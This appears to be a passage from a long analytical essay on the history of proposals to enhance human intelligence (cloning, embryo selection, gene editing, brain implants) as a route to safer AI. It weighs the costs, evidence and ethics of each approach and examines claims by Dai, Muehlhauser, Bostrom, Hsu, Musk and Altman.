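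One reader doubted that such thresholds existed, arguing that people accumulate knowledge, so the same species that invented windmills could later build space shuttles, and less able people might build them too, given more time. Dai replied that he was thinking of the next hundred years. If AI took longer than that, he expected enhancement or uploading to bring about the Singularity without any special effort. With that limit, the argument is about speed, since a task that would take 500 years could not be finished in time, even if it is possible in principle.

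Another reader, who thought unfriendly AI might be much easier than enhancement, asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would have even twice the chance of making an AI Friendly. Dai had none, but he expected such people to recognise an unacceptable risk and look for a less direct route, as long as they were at least as rational as current researchers. Someone else said that getting super-smart people to reduce the risk from AI is "itself an alignment problem", because they might decide to speed AI up or do nothing.

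Dai was also answering Yudkowsky's 2006 argument that waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal, while work on Friendly AI would do no harm. Dai thought this work could do harm by taking resources away from enhancement, leaking ideas to less careful people and provoking competitors. It would also be hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one. Dai argued that a Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one, while the difficulty of enhancing people doesn't necessarily depend on either. Enhancement therefore seemed to Dai more likely to be ready in time.

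That last argument covers only half of the task. Once enhanced people exist, they still have to build a Friendly AI before anyone else builds an unfriendly one. They would be more capable than today's researchers, but the task itself would be just as hard, so enhancement has to arrive early enough to leave them time to do this.

### An army of von Neumanns

The following year, Dai described what such people might achieve even if an intelligence explosion was impossible. *Modest Superintelligences* (Dai, 2012) proposes three stages, each based on von Neumann, who contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design.

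| Stage | Number of minds | Speed compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| MSI-1 | 100,000 clones | the same |
| MSI-2 | 10 billion emulations | 10 times |
| MSI-3 | 10²⁰ emulations | 1,000 times |

The clones would get the best education and learn from birth to work together on a goal such as building the second stage. In one year, the second stage's emulations would do as much thinking as von Neumann could do in 100 billion years. Dai wanted the nation that ran the project to gain an insurmountable lead in emulation. Otherwise he expected rival groups to copy emulated workers until the workers' incomes fell to subsistence, a future Hanson had predicted.

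Dai assumed that each clone would cost $10 million and put the total at about $100 billion, comparable to the Apollo programme. But 100,000 clones at that price would cost $1 trillion. His total fits 10,000 clones, the number he and his readers used in their discussion.

A more serious problem is regression to the mean. People with extreme scores usually owe them partly to good genes and partly to good luck, and a clone inherits only the genes. Suppose von Neumann was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average, and that genes account for a share *h* of the differences between people. The best guess for an average clone is then

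*h* × 6 SD above average.

If *h* is one half, as a reader assumed, the average clone would be three standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of 145. About one person in 740 scores that high, or 11 million people alive today. The clones would vary, and roughly 27 in 100,000 could be expected to match or exceed von Neumann. If *h* is 0.8, nearer the estimates from studies of adult twins, the average clone would have an IQ of 172, and about 2,300 in 100,000 would match or exceed him. Another reader argued that Dai should count from the average of von Neumann's own family, which was probably high. If that average was one standard deviation above the general one, the average clone's IQ when *h* is one half rises from 145 to about 152.

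Some of the luck happens in the womb. Clones have different fingerprints and small blood vessels, and one reader noted that the chemical identities of developing neurons are partly random. No school, however expensive, can reproduce these chance effects. Dai's budget could improve the clones' upbringing, but nobody knows which features of von Neumann's childhood mattered.

The upbringing also had to make the clones want what Dai wanted. One reader found this more fantastical than the enhancement itself, and was told that giving the children Yudkowsky's essays early might work well enough. Others warned of rebellious young men and called the plan totalitarian. Dai expected clones with the same upbringing to share values and so cooperate well. If he was right, they would also tend to make the same errors, and few of the 100,000 would be inclined to notice them.

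Nobody could clone a human either. A reader warned that each success would involve many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children, and later work on monkeys supports this. In 2018 Zhen Liu and colleagues in Shanghai reported the first macaques cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy infants. Two infants cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. At the rate achieved with fetal cells, 100,000 clones would require about a million surrogate mothers. The method also needs an intact cell nucleus, and von Neumann died in 1957, so a real project would have to clone someone else.

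If cloning turned out not to be worth doing, Dai would settle for "MSI-0.9", a project to gather the 10,000 ablest people alive and set them to work, though he thought the ten-thousandth would be much less productive than the first. This was the Singularity Institute's search for talent on a far larger scale. It would also have avoided waiting a generation for clones to grow up. The oldest clones from a programme that began in 2012 would now be about thirteen.

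### Muehlhauser's reckoning

Justin Shovelain, another participant in these discussions, had meanwhile written a draft arguing that intelligence amplification should come before AI. By his account, most of the two dozen or so people he showed it to agreed or nearly agreed. Dai, who had read it, said its argument was much the same as his own and was surprised that so few people defended the opposite order. In 2013 Muehlhauser used Shovelain's notes in his own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion, though without much confidence.

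Muehlhauser thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. He did not believe it required people with IQs above 200. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves much as IQ rises above about 140, and said he knew too many very intelligent people with terrible ideas about what an AI should do.

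A reader replied that the important question was whether a team that believed it had built a Friendly AI would be right. People with an IQ of 200 might be right more often on the first attempt, even if people with an IQ of 150 could eventually succeed. This is a good answer to Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years, which assumes that researchers live long enough to correct their mistakes.

Enhancement would help safety most if only safety researchers had it. Muehlhauser thought such a technology would be very hard to keep secret, but imagined that if a treatment also carried a 10 per cent risk of cancer, a few people devoted to Friendly AI might accept it when most AI researchers would not. Another reader suggested that MIRI pay for its staff to use genetic methods on their children and raise them to care about the problem, which would have revived the argument over consent.

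Muehlhauser expected any powerful method to spread widely instead, and to speed up science and the economy in general. This worried him most, because he leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth had a better chance of building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had argued for that view the same year, on the grounds that many teams with plenty of computers can work on AI in parallel, while Friendly AI depends on a long chain of insights, each of which builds on the last. Extra money and people would therefore speed up work on AI more than work on Friendly AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with the Institute, suggested in favour of enhancement that smarter designers might rely more on understanding and less on computing power, but Muehlhauser doubted that this would change the outcome.

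### Two rates and a head start

The positions are easier to compare as a race. Suppose that, at the current pace, safety work needs *S* more years and work on AI's capabilities needs *C* years. Enhanced people start work after *T* years, and multiply the pace of safety work by *a* and of capability work by *c*. If *T* is smaller than both *S* and *C*, safety work finishes first only if

*a* ÷ *c* > (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*C* − *T*).

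Suppose *S* = 60 and *C* = 40, so capability work has a 20-year head start, and the enhanced people arrive after 25 years.

| Effect of the enhanced people | Capability work finishes | Safety work finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | year 40 | year 60 |
| Both kinds of work go twice as fast | year 32.5 | year 42.5 |
| Safety 3 times as fast, capability 1.2 times | year 37.5 | year 36.7 |
| Safety twice as fast, capability half as fast | year 55 | year 42.5 |

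If enhancement speeds up safety and capability work equally, safety work still finishes second, and the disaster comes seven and a half years sooner. For safety work to finish first, enhancement must speed it up more than 2.3 times as much as capability work. The required ratio falls to 1.7 if the enhanced people arrive after 10 years and rises to 5 if they arrive after 35. After 40 years, they are too late. Enhanced people with better judgement might also stop working on AI or persuade others to slow down, in which case even a modest gain for safety is enough (last row).

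*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that enhancement would favour safety work, because good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do. People can reach an unfriendly AI by trial and error, learning from each failure they survive, but a Friendly AI must work the first time. Its builders therefore need theory and foresight, which come from intelligence.

Its sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the opposing reasons and says that some of them are misleading as stated. Capability researchers can quickly tell what helps because they have working systems to test, and a new training method often combines with many existing designs. Safety researchers cannot yet examine the systems they most fear. They often discover that an approach will fail, which narrows the search but produces nothing to build on. Everyone must also understand the earlier failures before contributing, so extra people help less.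 Safety work may therefore gain mostly from a few extremely able people, while capability work also gains from large numbers of moderately able ones.

This is a strong point against Roko's plan for the whole population and a weaker one against Dai's. AI's development since 2013 also somewhat supports Dai's case. Much of the progress came from larger training runs, which depend more on money and chips than on rare insight, so a few thousand geniuses might not have sped it up much directly. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that AI companies would use high salaries and prestige to recruit enhanced people, as they already do with gifted people. That would raise *c* whatever the nature of the work.

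The case for better judgement is equally uncertain. Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to save time by neglecting safety. *HIA and X-risk part 1* adds that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously more able than themselves. A commenter on the sequel objected that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence".

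His evidence is suggestive, but most of those millions have never studied the subject and have other work to do. A better test would compare more and less intelligent people who had spent equal time on it. Nobody in the debate had such a comparison, so the claim that enhancement improves decisions about AI is unproven. Dai's plan is safest if AI slows down for some other reason while the children grow up.

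### Why the Institute stayed with AI

The Singularity Institute did not deny that enhanced people might be useful. People there and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, even agreed that it would probably be better if brain emulations arrived before an AI designed from scratch. An emulation starts with human values, and its makers have less opportunity to trade safety for speed, because a copy that works at all should be fairly close to the original. But this did not mean the Singularity Institute should fund emulation, because brain research might first teach engineers enough to build an unfriendly AI that imitated parts of the brain.

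In 2006, Yudkowsky argued for continuing work on Friendly AI, assuming that holding back would help in only a small range of cases. Dai's objection greatly widens that range. Dai also proposed, as a compromise, that researchers work only on subjects of little use to anyone building an unfriendly AI, such as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean. He considered decision theory riskier and the study of uncertainty about logical facts riskier still, and MIRI worked on both.

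A more practical argument was that the theory of safe AI might need decades of thought that nobody could hurry later, so somebody had to start early even if enhanced people would eventually finish the job. One reader suggested writing better textbooks on Friendly AI for the enhanced people to use. A few researchers could make a difference to the theory, but they could not pay for Dai's clones. Enhancement also had other sponsors. Readers of Dai's 2012 post noted that BGI, a Chinese genetics institute, was already analysing the DNA of exceptionally intelligent people to find the variants that affect intelligence.

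## From 2014: Embryo selection and how far it could raise intelligence

BGI's project was too small to succeed. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who worked with BGI's laboratory, reported in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that it had DNA from more than 2,000 gifted people. He estimated that finding most of the relevant variants would take about a million people, because each variant has a tiny effect. In 2013 a consortium that studied 126,559 people found only three variants reliably linked to years of schooling, each associated with about one month of schooling.

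Geneticists find such variants by comparing many people's DNA at a million or so places and checking which versions are slightly more common among those who score higher. They then add up the small effects to get a polygenic score, which is used to predict a person's trait. Neither step requires knowing what any of the variants does in the brain.

### Choosing the best of ten

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos and can test a few cells from each for serious genetic diseases. With a polygenic score, it could also estimate which embryo would become the most intelligent person. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much the parents would gain, compared with picking an embryo at random:

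expected gain = *m* × *σ* × *r*

Here *m* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with an SD of 1, where *n* is the number of embryos. The spread *σ* is the SD of the genetic differences in IQ among embryos of the same couple. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between the predicted differences and the real genetic ones, so it is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one.

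Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points. That figure follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ, since about half of the genetic variance lies between families and half among children of the same parents:

*σ* = 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

For ten embryos *m* is 1.54, so with a spread of 7.5 points, perfect prediction gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain falls to about 3.5 points. If genes account for 80 per cent of the variance, the spread rises to about 9.5 points.

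| Embryos | Expected maximum (*m*) | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with an accuracy of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.3 |

A hundred times as many embryos only doubles the gain, because embryos far above the average are rare. Couples would also gain less than the table shows. One round of IVF often yields fewer than ten usable embryos, and many transfers fail, so a couple may have to use their second or third choice.

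The gain also depends on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that excluding only the embryos at highest risk of a disease reduces the risk very little, whereas choosing the one at lowest risk can reduce it substantially. The same is true of IQ. Parents who discarded the lowest-scoring of ten embryos and chose at random among the rest would gain only about 1.3 points, even with perfect prediction.

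None of this comes close to superintelligence. Average parents who chose perfectly among 1,000 embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 124, which one person in twenty already exceeds. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the next fifty years.

### Several generations in the laboratory

Much larger gains would require repeating the selection, a method called iterated embryo selection. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) dates the method to the Institute's own work in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Each round would start from a higher average, and crossing different lines would create new variation to select from. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that a round might take six months or less, so ten generations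 would take about five years instead of 250.

In "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the embryo with the highest expected intelligence from every ten, generation after generation, would raise IQ by less than 65 points over five generations and less than 130 over ten. These are upper limits, because selection gradually uses up the variation. If ten generations brought the full 130 points, the average child would have an IQ of 230. By comparison, on a bell curve, the most intelligent of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have had an IQ of about 200.

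That result depends heavily on accurate prediction. With an accuracy of 0.3, ten rounds would add at most 35 points, enough to raise an average IQ of 100 to 135, which one person in a hundred already has. The accuracy would probably also fall from round to round. Most variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but lie near variants that do. Each new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these markers from the variants they track.

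An article in The New Atlantis called the scheme ridiculous. It argued that farmers succeed without understanding genes because they can see which cow is bigger, whereas nobody can see how intelligent an embryo will be. This is wrong as a general objection, since dairy breeders already select young bulls by their DNA, before the bulls have daughters whose milk can be measured. But breeders keep measuring the milk of later generations and use the results to correct their predictions. A laboratory running ten human generations in five years would have no such check until the first children grew up.

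The article's other technical objection is stronger. Some embryos may be easier than others to turn into stem cells, so the laboratory would unintentionally select for whatever makes cells grow well in a dish. Some genes active in stem cells are also active in cancers, and a harmful effect that appears only in adults would go unnoticed for decades.

Inbreeding is another problem. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that dealing with it requires either starting with many donors or using some of the method's selective power to remove harmful recessive variants. With many donors, each child would be only distantly related to the couple raising it. Parents who want a child of their own might refuse the most powerful version of the technology.

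### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu asked how far selection could go in principle. From a noisy analysis of several thousand people, he estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, most of them fairly rare and slightly harmful. If their effects add up, one SD corresponds to about 100 (√10,000) extra favourable variants. Von Neumann, at six SD above average, would have had about 600 more than an average person. Someone with the favourable version at all 10,000 places would be about 100 SD above average.

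Hsu acknowledged that the figure of 100 is a simplification that does not account for how rare the unfavourable variants are. In his more detailed example, an average person has 1,000 of them and a person three SD above average has 900. One SD therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 gives a gain of 30 SD. That is still five times as far above average as von Neumann, and far beyond the range in which IQ scores are meaningful.

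In an essay for Nautilus, Hsu imagined that such a person might combine nearly perfect recall, very fast calculation and several simultaneous trains of thought. He cited farming as evidence that populations can change this much. Breeders have selected some maize for high oil content and some for low for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day.

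*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, a biologist's 2016 post on Freethought Blogs, rejected the idea that anyone could turn every gene for intelligence up to its maximum and get a superhuman. It also complained that Hsu had no idea what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. Hsu, however, had argued that the genes' effects add up. People's IQs resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, with a correlation of 0.82 for identical twins raised together and 0.47 for ordinary siblings. Rare variants also seldom interact in ways that distinguish one person from another, because two people seldom differ in both variants of any given pair.

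This is good evidence about the differences between living people, but weak evidence about someone with no unfavourable variants. If each harmful variant does more harm in a brain that already has many, then each one removed brings a smaller gain than the last.

Variants also affect more than one trait. Dairy cows bred for milk became less fertile, and hens that lay every day have fragile bones because eggshells use up so much calcium. Chicken breeding suggests that selection can push a trait beyond its natural range, but that the animal's health may suffer. Within the ordinary range, variants linked to intelligence mostly go with better health, but this may not hold at 30 SD, or even at 10.

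In *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a reader argued that even someone three standard deviations above von Neumann might not count as superintelligent, because they could perhaps master any field but would not have time to master all of them. A few hundred such people, each in a different field, might count as superintelligent together.

### Why Bostrom still expected machines to overtake biology

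In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that genetic technology could probably produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, in a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived. Besides iterated selection, he considered "spell-checking" a genome, which means replacing its rare harmful variants with the usual versions.

He nevertheless expected machines to go much further, because better genes would improve the brain's design but could not remove its physical limits. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and a computer can send them at close to the speed of light. The skull limits the size of the brain, whereas engineers can add hardware to a machine, copy it and edit it.

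In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines and would bring the machines sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier. Dai held a similar view but also wanted to delay AI while the children grew up. The New Atlantis later gave nearly the opposite account of Bostrom's position, reporting that he wanted enhanced people so that humanity would stand a chance against superintelligent robots.

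By the forecasts of the time, children born through iterated selection might just have been adults when human-level AI arrived. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. If scientists had started iterated selection in 2020 and spent five years on it, the first children would have been in their mid-twenties in 2050. But the necessary eggs and sperm did not exist in 2020, and AI has advanced much faster than those researchers expected.

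### What the scores predict now

In 2014 Hsu forecast that within about a decade a predictor might explain 60 or 70 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. He was roughly right about the rate of progress for height. Loic Yengo and colleagues (2022) used data from 5.4 million people to build a score that explains about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Scores for intelligence are much weaker, partly because few large studies give participants a good intelligence test. The UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people, gave participants two minutes to answer thirteen questions.

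A score can also look better than it is because parents' genes affect the home they provide. A variant may be more common among high scorers because educated parents tend to carry it, even if it does nothing to a child's brain. Such a variant is useless for choosing between siblings, who share a home. Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) compared about 178,000 siblings and found that the estimated effects of variants shrank by about half for years of schooling but only about a tenth for height. The figure for cognitive ability was in between.

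Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) made the best-known estimate of what selection could achieve with the scores then available. They combined theory with simulated embryos and put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points. The scores explained about 5 per cent of the differences in IQ, an accuracy of about 0.3, and at that accuracy Shulman and Bostrom's formula gives 2.6 points for five embryos. Karavani's team also looked at real families with up to twenty children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

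Later estimates are higher because polygenic scores have improved. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by enthusiasts for genetic enhancement, also gives 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for 200, so critics and supporters agree about the size of the effect. With a gain of 6 points, the chosen child would be more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling about two times in three.

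Several American companies now sell predictions of embryos' intelligence. In 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye colour along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

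Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup*, describes the same figure as a gap between a couple's embryos. If it is the distance from the lowest embryo to the highest, choosing the highest would gain about 7 points over a random choice, or half the figure. That gain is not far above the independent estimates, but a parent could easily read the figure as a promised gain of 14 points.

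The table shows how much of the variation in IQ a score would have to explain to produce each gain, assuming it loses no accuracy among siblings. The table also includes the ceiling for common variants from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on Gwern Branwen's website.

| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos | Share of IQ variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.3, as in 2019 | 3.5 | 5% |
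| The Infinitesimal | 6 | 14% |
| Nucleus, as half of 14.3 | 7 | 19% |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 9 | 33% |
| Hsu's forecast for the mid-2020s | 13 | 65% |

The most relevant evidence available comes from testing a score on adult siblings. Companies and researchers cannot yet test it on children born from selected embryos, because those children are too young for their adult IQ to be known. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer risk, warns that such scores work less well within families than in the general population and that nobody has fully tested them in embryos. They also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the participants in the original studies, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out. Most of those participants had European ancestors.

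### Editing embryos and growing eggs

Parents selecting embryos can choose only among the genetic combinations they happen to produce, which is the main limit on selection and one that editing would avoid. *Embryo editing*, also on Branwen's website, estimated in the 2010s that changing the 15 variants with the largest reported effects would add about 6 points, and that changing 30 would add about 14, more than the ceiling for choosing the best of ten embryos. The estimates assume that the variants cause the differences in intelligence, and editing a variant that is only a marker would achieve nothing. The largest effects reported in a small study also tend to be overestimates.

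The procedure is also dangerous. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) found that cutting the DNA of human embryos with the editing tool CRISPR often made them lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editors change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and several American companies now hope to use them on embryos to prevent disease. Hsu's maximal person would need the right version at all 10,000 places, but nobody has safely made even thirty such changes in a human embryo.

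Iterated selection is still not possible because no one has made usable human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. Japanese scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells. In 2018 a team in Kyoto grew human cells to the stage of immature precursors of eggs, which The New Atlantis described as the first human eggs made in a laboratory. In 2025 Nuria Marti Gutierrez and colleagues in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and induced the eggs to discard half the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs grew for about six days, and they had abnormal chromosomes. This method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it would not supply the large numbers of eggs that iterated selection needs.

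*Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum reference page, cites forecasters who expect the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm to happen in the 2030s. Even if they are right, a laboratory would have to repeat the process several times without damage accumulating, and the resulting children would not start work until about the 2060s.

### Objections, replies and the law

The consent problem is different for selection than for Yudkowsky's plan to operate on infants. Selection doesn't change a child's genes, and a different embryo would have become a different person. It is therefore hard to say how the choice harmed the child, unless its life is so bad that it would rather not exist. This defence applies less to editing and repeated breeding in the laboratory, which can introduce damage that nobody chose. In *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher de Araujo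 compared selection with editing and thought selection deserved more attention because it was likely to reach the market sooner.

The New Atlantis argues that selection treats a child as an object designed to suit its parents instead of a gift to be loved unconditionally. Defenders such as Savulescu reply that parents already try to give their children advantages, and that they can still love a child they selected, whatever it achieves. That reply is convincing for a gain of a few points, though parents who have paid $50,000 for a clever child may find it harder to accept an ordinary one. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses the companies of pressing parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life.

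Whether such competition is wasteful depends on the trait. A participant in *SRG 4* noted that if everyone selects for height, much of the advantage cancels out, because the benefit comes from being taller than others. Intelligence is partly like this, since people compete for the same jobs, but intelligent people can also produce things that benefit everyone, such as a new vaccine. Cost is a more immediate worry, because some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford, as D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring*. Hsu thought national health services should solve this by offering the technology to everyone. At present the advantage is only a few IQ points, much smaller than the effect of severe iodine deficiency.

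Recent research has found less public hostility to embryo selection than older surveys did. Approval of testing embryos for intelligence ranged from 13 to 28 per cent in studies that the EA Forum page cites. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study in which 61 per cent of Americans were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 participants had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

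Professionals are more cautious. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, cites several professional societies that warn the screening is not ready for clinics. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that scientists are divided.

The law differs widely between countries. No federal law in the United States forbids parents to select embryos for intelligence, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which doctors would edit embryos and implant them. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. But the Guardian reported in 2025 that some couples were getting their embryos' genetic data from British clinics and sending it to an American company, Herasight, for ranking. British clinics are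 also forbidden to use laboratory-grown eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy.

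## 2016–2026: Brain implants, and enhancement as a reason to delay AI

Genetic selection can help only people who are not yet born, but an implant could in principle enhance an adult. Since 2017, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued that people should merge with AI or risk losing out to it. Yudkowsky and MIRI thought that nobody could keep up with AI, but they came to value enhancement because enhanced people might work out how to make AI safe if governments halted its development for long enough.

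### The case for merging

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop implants that connect brains to computers. He explained his reasons to the writer Tim Urban, whose essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* appeared in 2017. Musk argued that people are already partly machine, because phones and computers extend their memory and abilities. He thought the connection was too slow, especially from person to device, since a phone can show a picture instantly but its owner has to reply with two thumbs. He feared that without a faster link, people would become like house cats to a superior AI. He argued that if many people had such a link, AI would be an extension of their wills, and no single company or government could monopolise it.

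Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to dominate the planet, so he wanted humans and AI to form one team. He wrote that this merge could happen through electrodes or a close friendship with a chatbot, and called it "probably our best-case scenario". In January 2026 he and several scientists launched a company, Merge Labs, with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to carry signals by ultrasound, which would avoid putting wires into brain tissue. At launch it had a research plan but no working device.

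Neither argument includes a reason why the human half of a merged mind would stay in charge. With a fast link, a person could give an AI orders more quickly, and could also be misled more quickly if the AI were badly designed. The link helps people control an AI only if the AI already does what they want, so it doesn't solve the alignment problem.

### What the implants can do

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been unable to move below the neck since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a magazine article with the same title as Altman's post. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and a computer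 translates it into cursor movement. He had previously used a screen with a stick in his mouth. Vance presents him as a forerunner of the merge of human and artificial intelligence, but the implant mainly lets him do what other people do with a mouse.

By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In early October the company reported that one of them had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record") (2026). Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports that the company had trained its decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which also made the system several times faster to calibrate.

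Neuralink has measured speed with a game in which the player selects one highlighted square after another on a grid. For a grid of *N* squares,

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds.

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits, so a rate of 11.32 bits per second would mean about seven correct selections every six seconds. That is slightly faster than most people manage with a mouse, and it would be a great improvement for someone who cannot use one.

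The information rate of speech is harder to measure because it depends on how predictable the words are. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second in all of them. They measured how predictable each syllable is given only the one before it. A listener who follows the whole sentence can predict much more, which lowers the estimate for English text to about one bit per letter. At 160 words a minute and five letters a word, that is about 13 bits per second.

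Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) applied similar reasoning to typing, video games, memory contests and other tasks in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They concluded that human thought and deliberate action proceed at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied people using a mouse | 8–10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
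| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech, judging each syllable by the one before | 39 |
| Speech, allowing for the whole context | 13 |
| Thought and deliberate action | 10 |

Zheng and Meister predicted that if Musk had an implant, he would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that this figure leaves out most of what the brain does, such as constantly adjusting dozens of muscles to keep a person upright. Their objection is correct, but it does little to support Musk's case for implants. He wants people to exchange ideas with AI faster, and sending data about someone's balance would not do that.

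*Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, gives a far higher figure for the company's own implant, more than 200 bits per second. Paradromics obtained it by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from their brain activity. The result shows that electrodes can carry much more than 10 bits per second, but not that a person could make decisions at a rate of 200 bits per second.

Musk's forecasts have not held up well so far. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use such devices in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. In August 2024 he said Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in about five years, which is 88,000 times the 2026 record. The company's trials are still for patients. *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the company had opened enrolment for a study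 of whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis from the nerve disease ALS use computers. In another trial, the implant turns imagined speech into audible words in the patient's former voice, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company has not yet published peer-reviewed data.

### Why a healthy person might not want one

In *Superintelligence*, published two years before Musk founded Neuralink, Bostrom argued against brain implants for healthy people. Electrodes can cause infection and bleeding, and they can shift out of place. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients who received deep brain implants later did worse on verbal fluency, attention and memory than patients without them. Someone with a severe illness may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify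 them. Bostrom thought an ordinary computer could provide most of the likely benefits.

His main argument was that a faster connection to the brain would not speed up understanding. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very well adapted to interpreting them. People read slowly because understanding takes time, and a cable into the brain would only deliver the words sooner. To speed up understanding, engineers would have to enhance nearly the whole brain, and by then they could build a complete artificial mind that didn't need to be implanted.

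No one can simply load knowledge into a brain either, because each person develops their own patterns of neural activity for concepts such as "justice" or "prime number". The *If Anyone Builds It* website adds that if scientists began to decode these patterns, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could finish the work.

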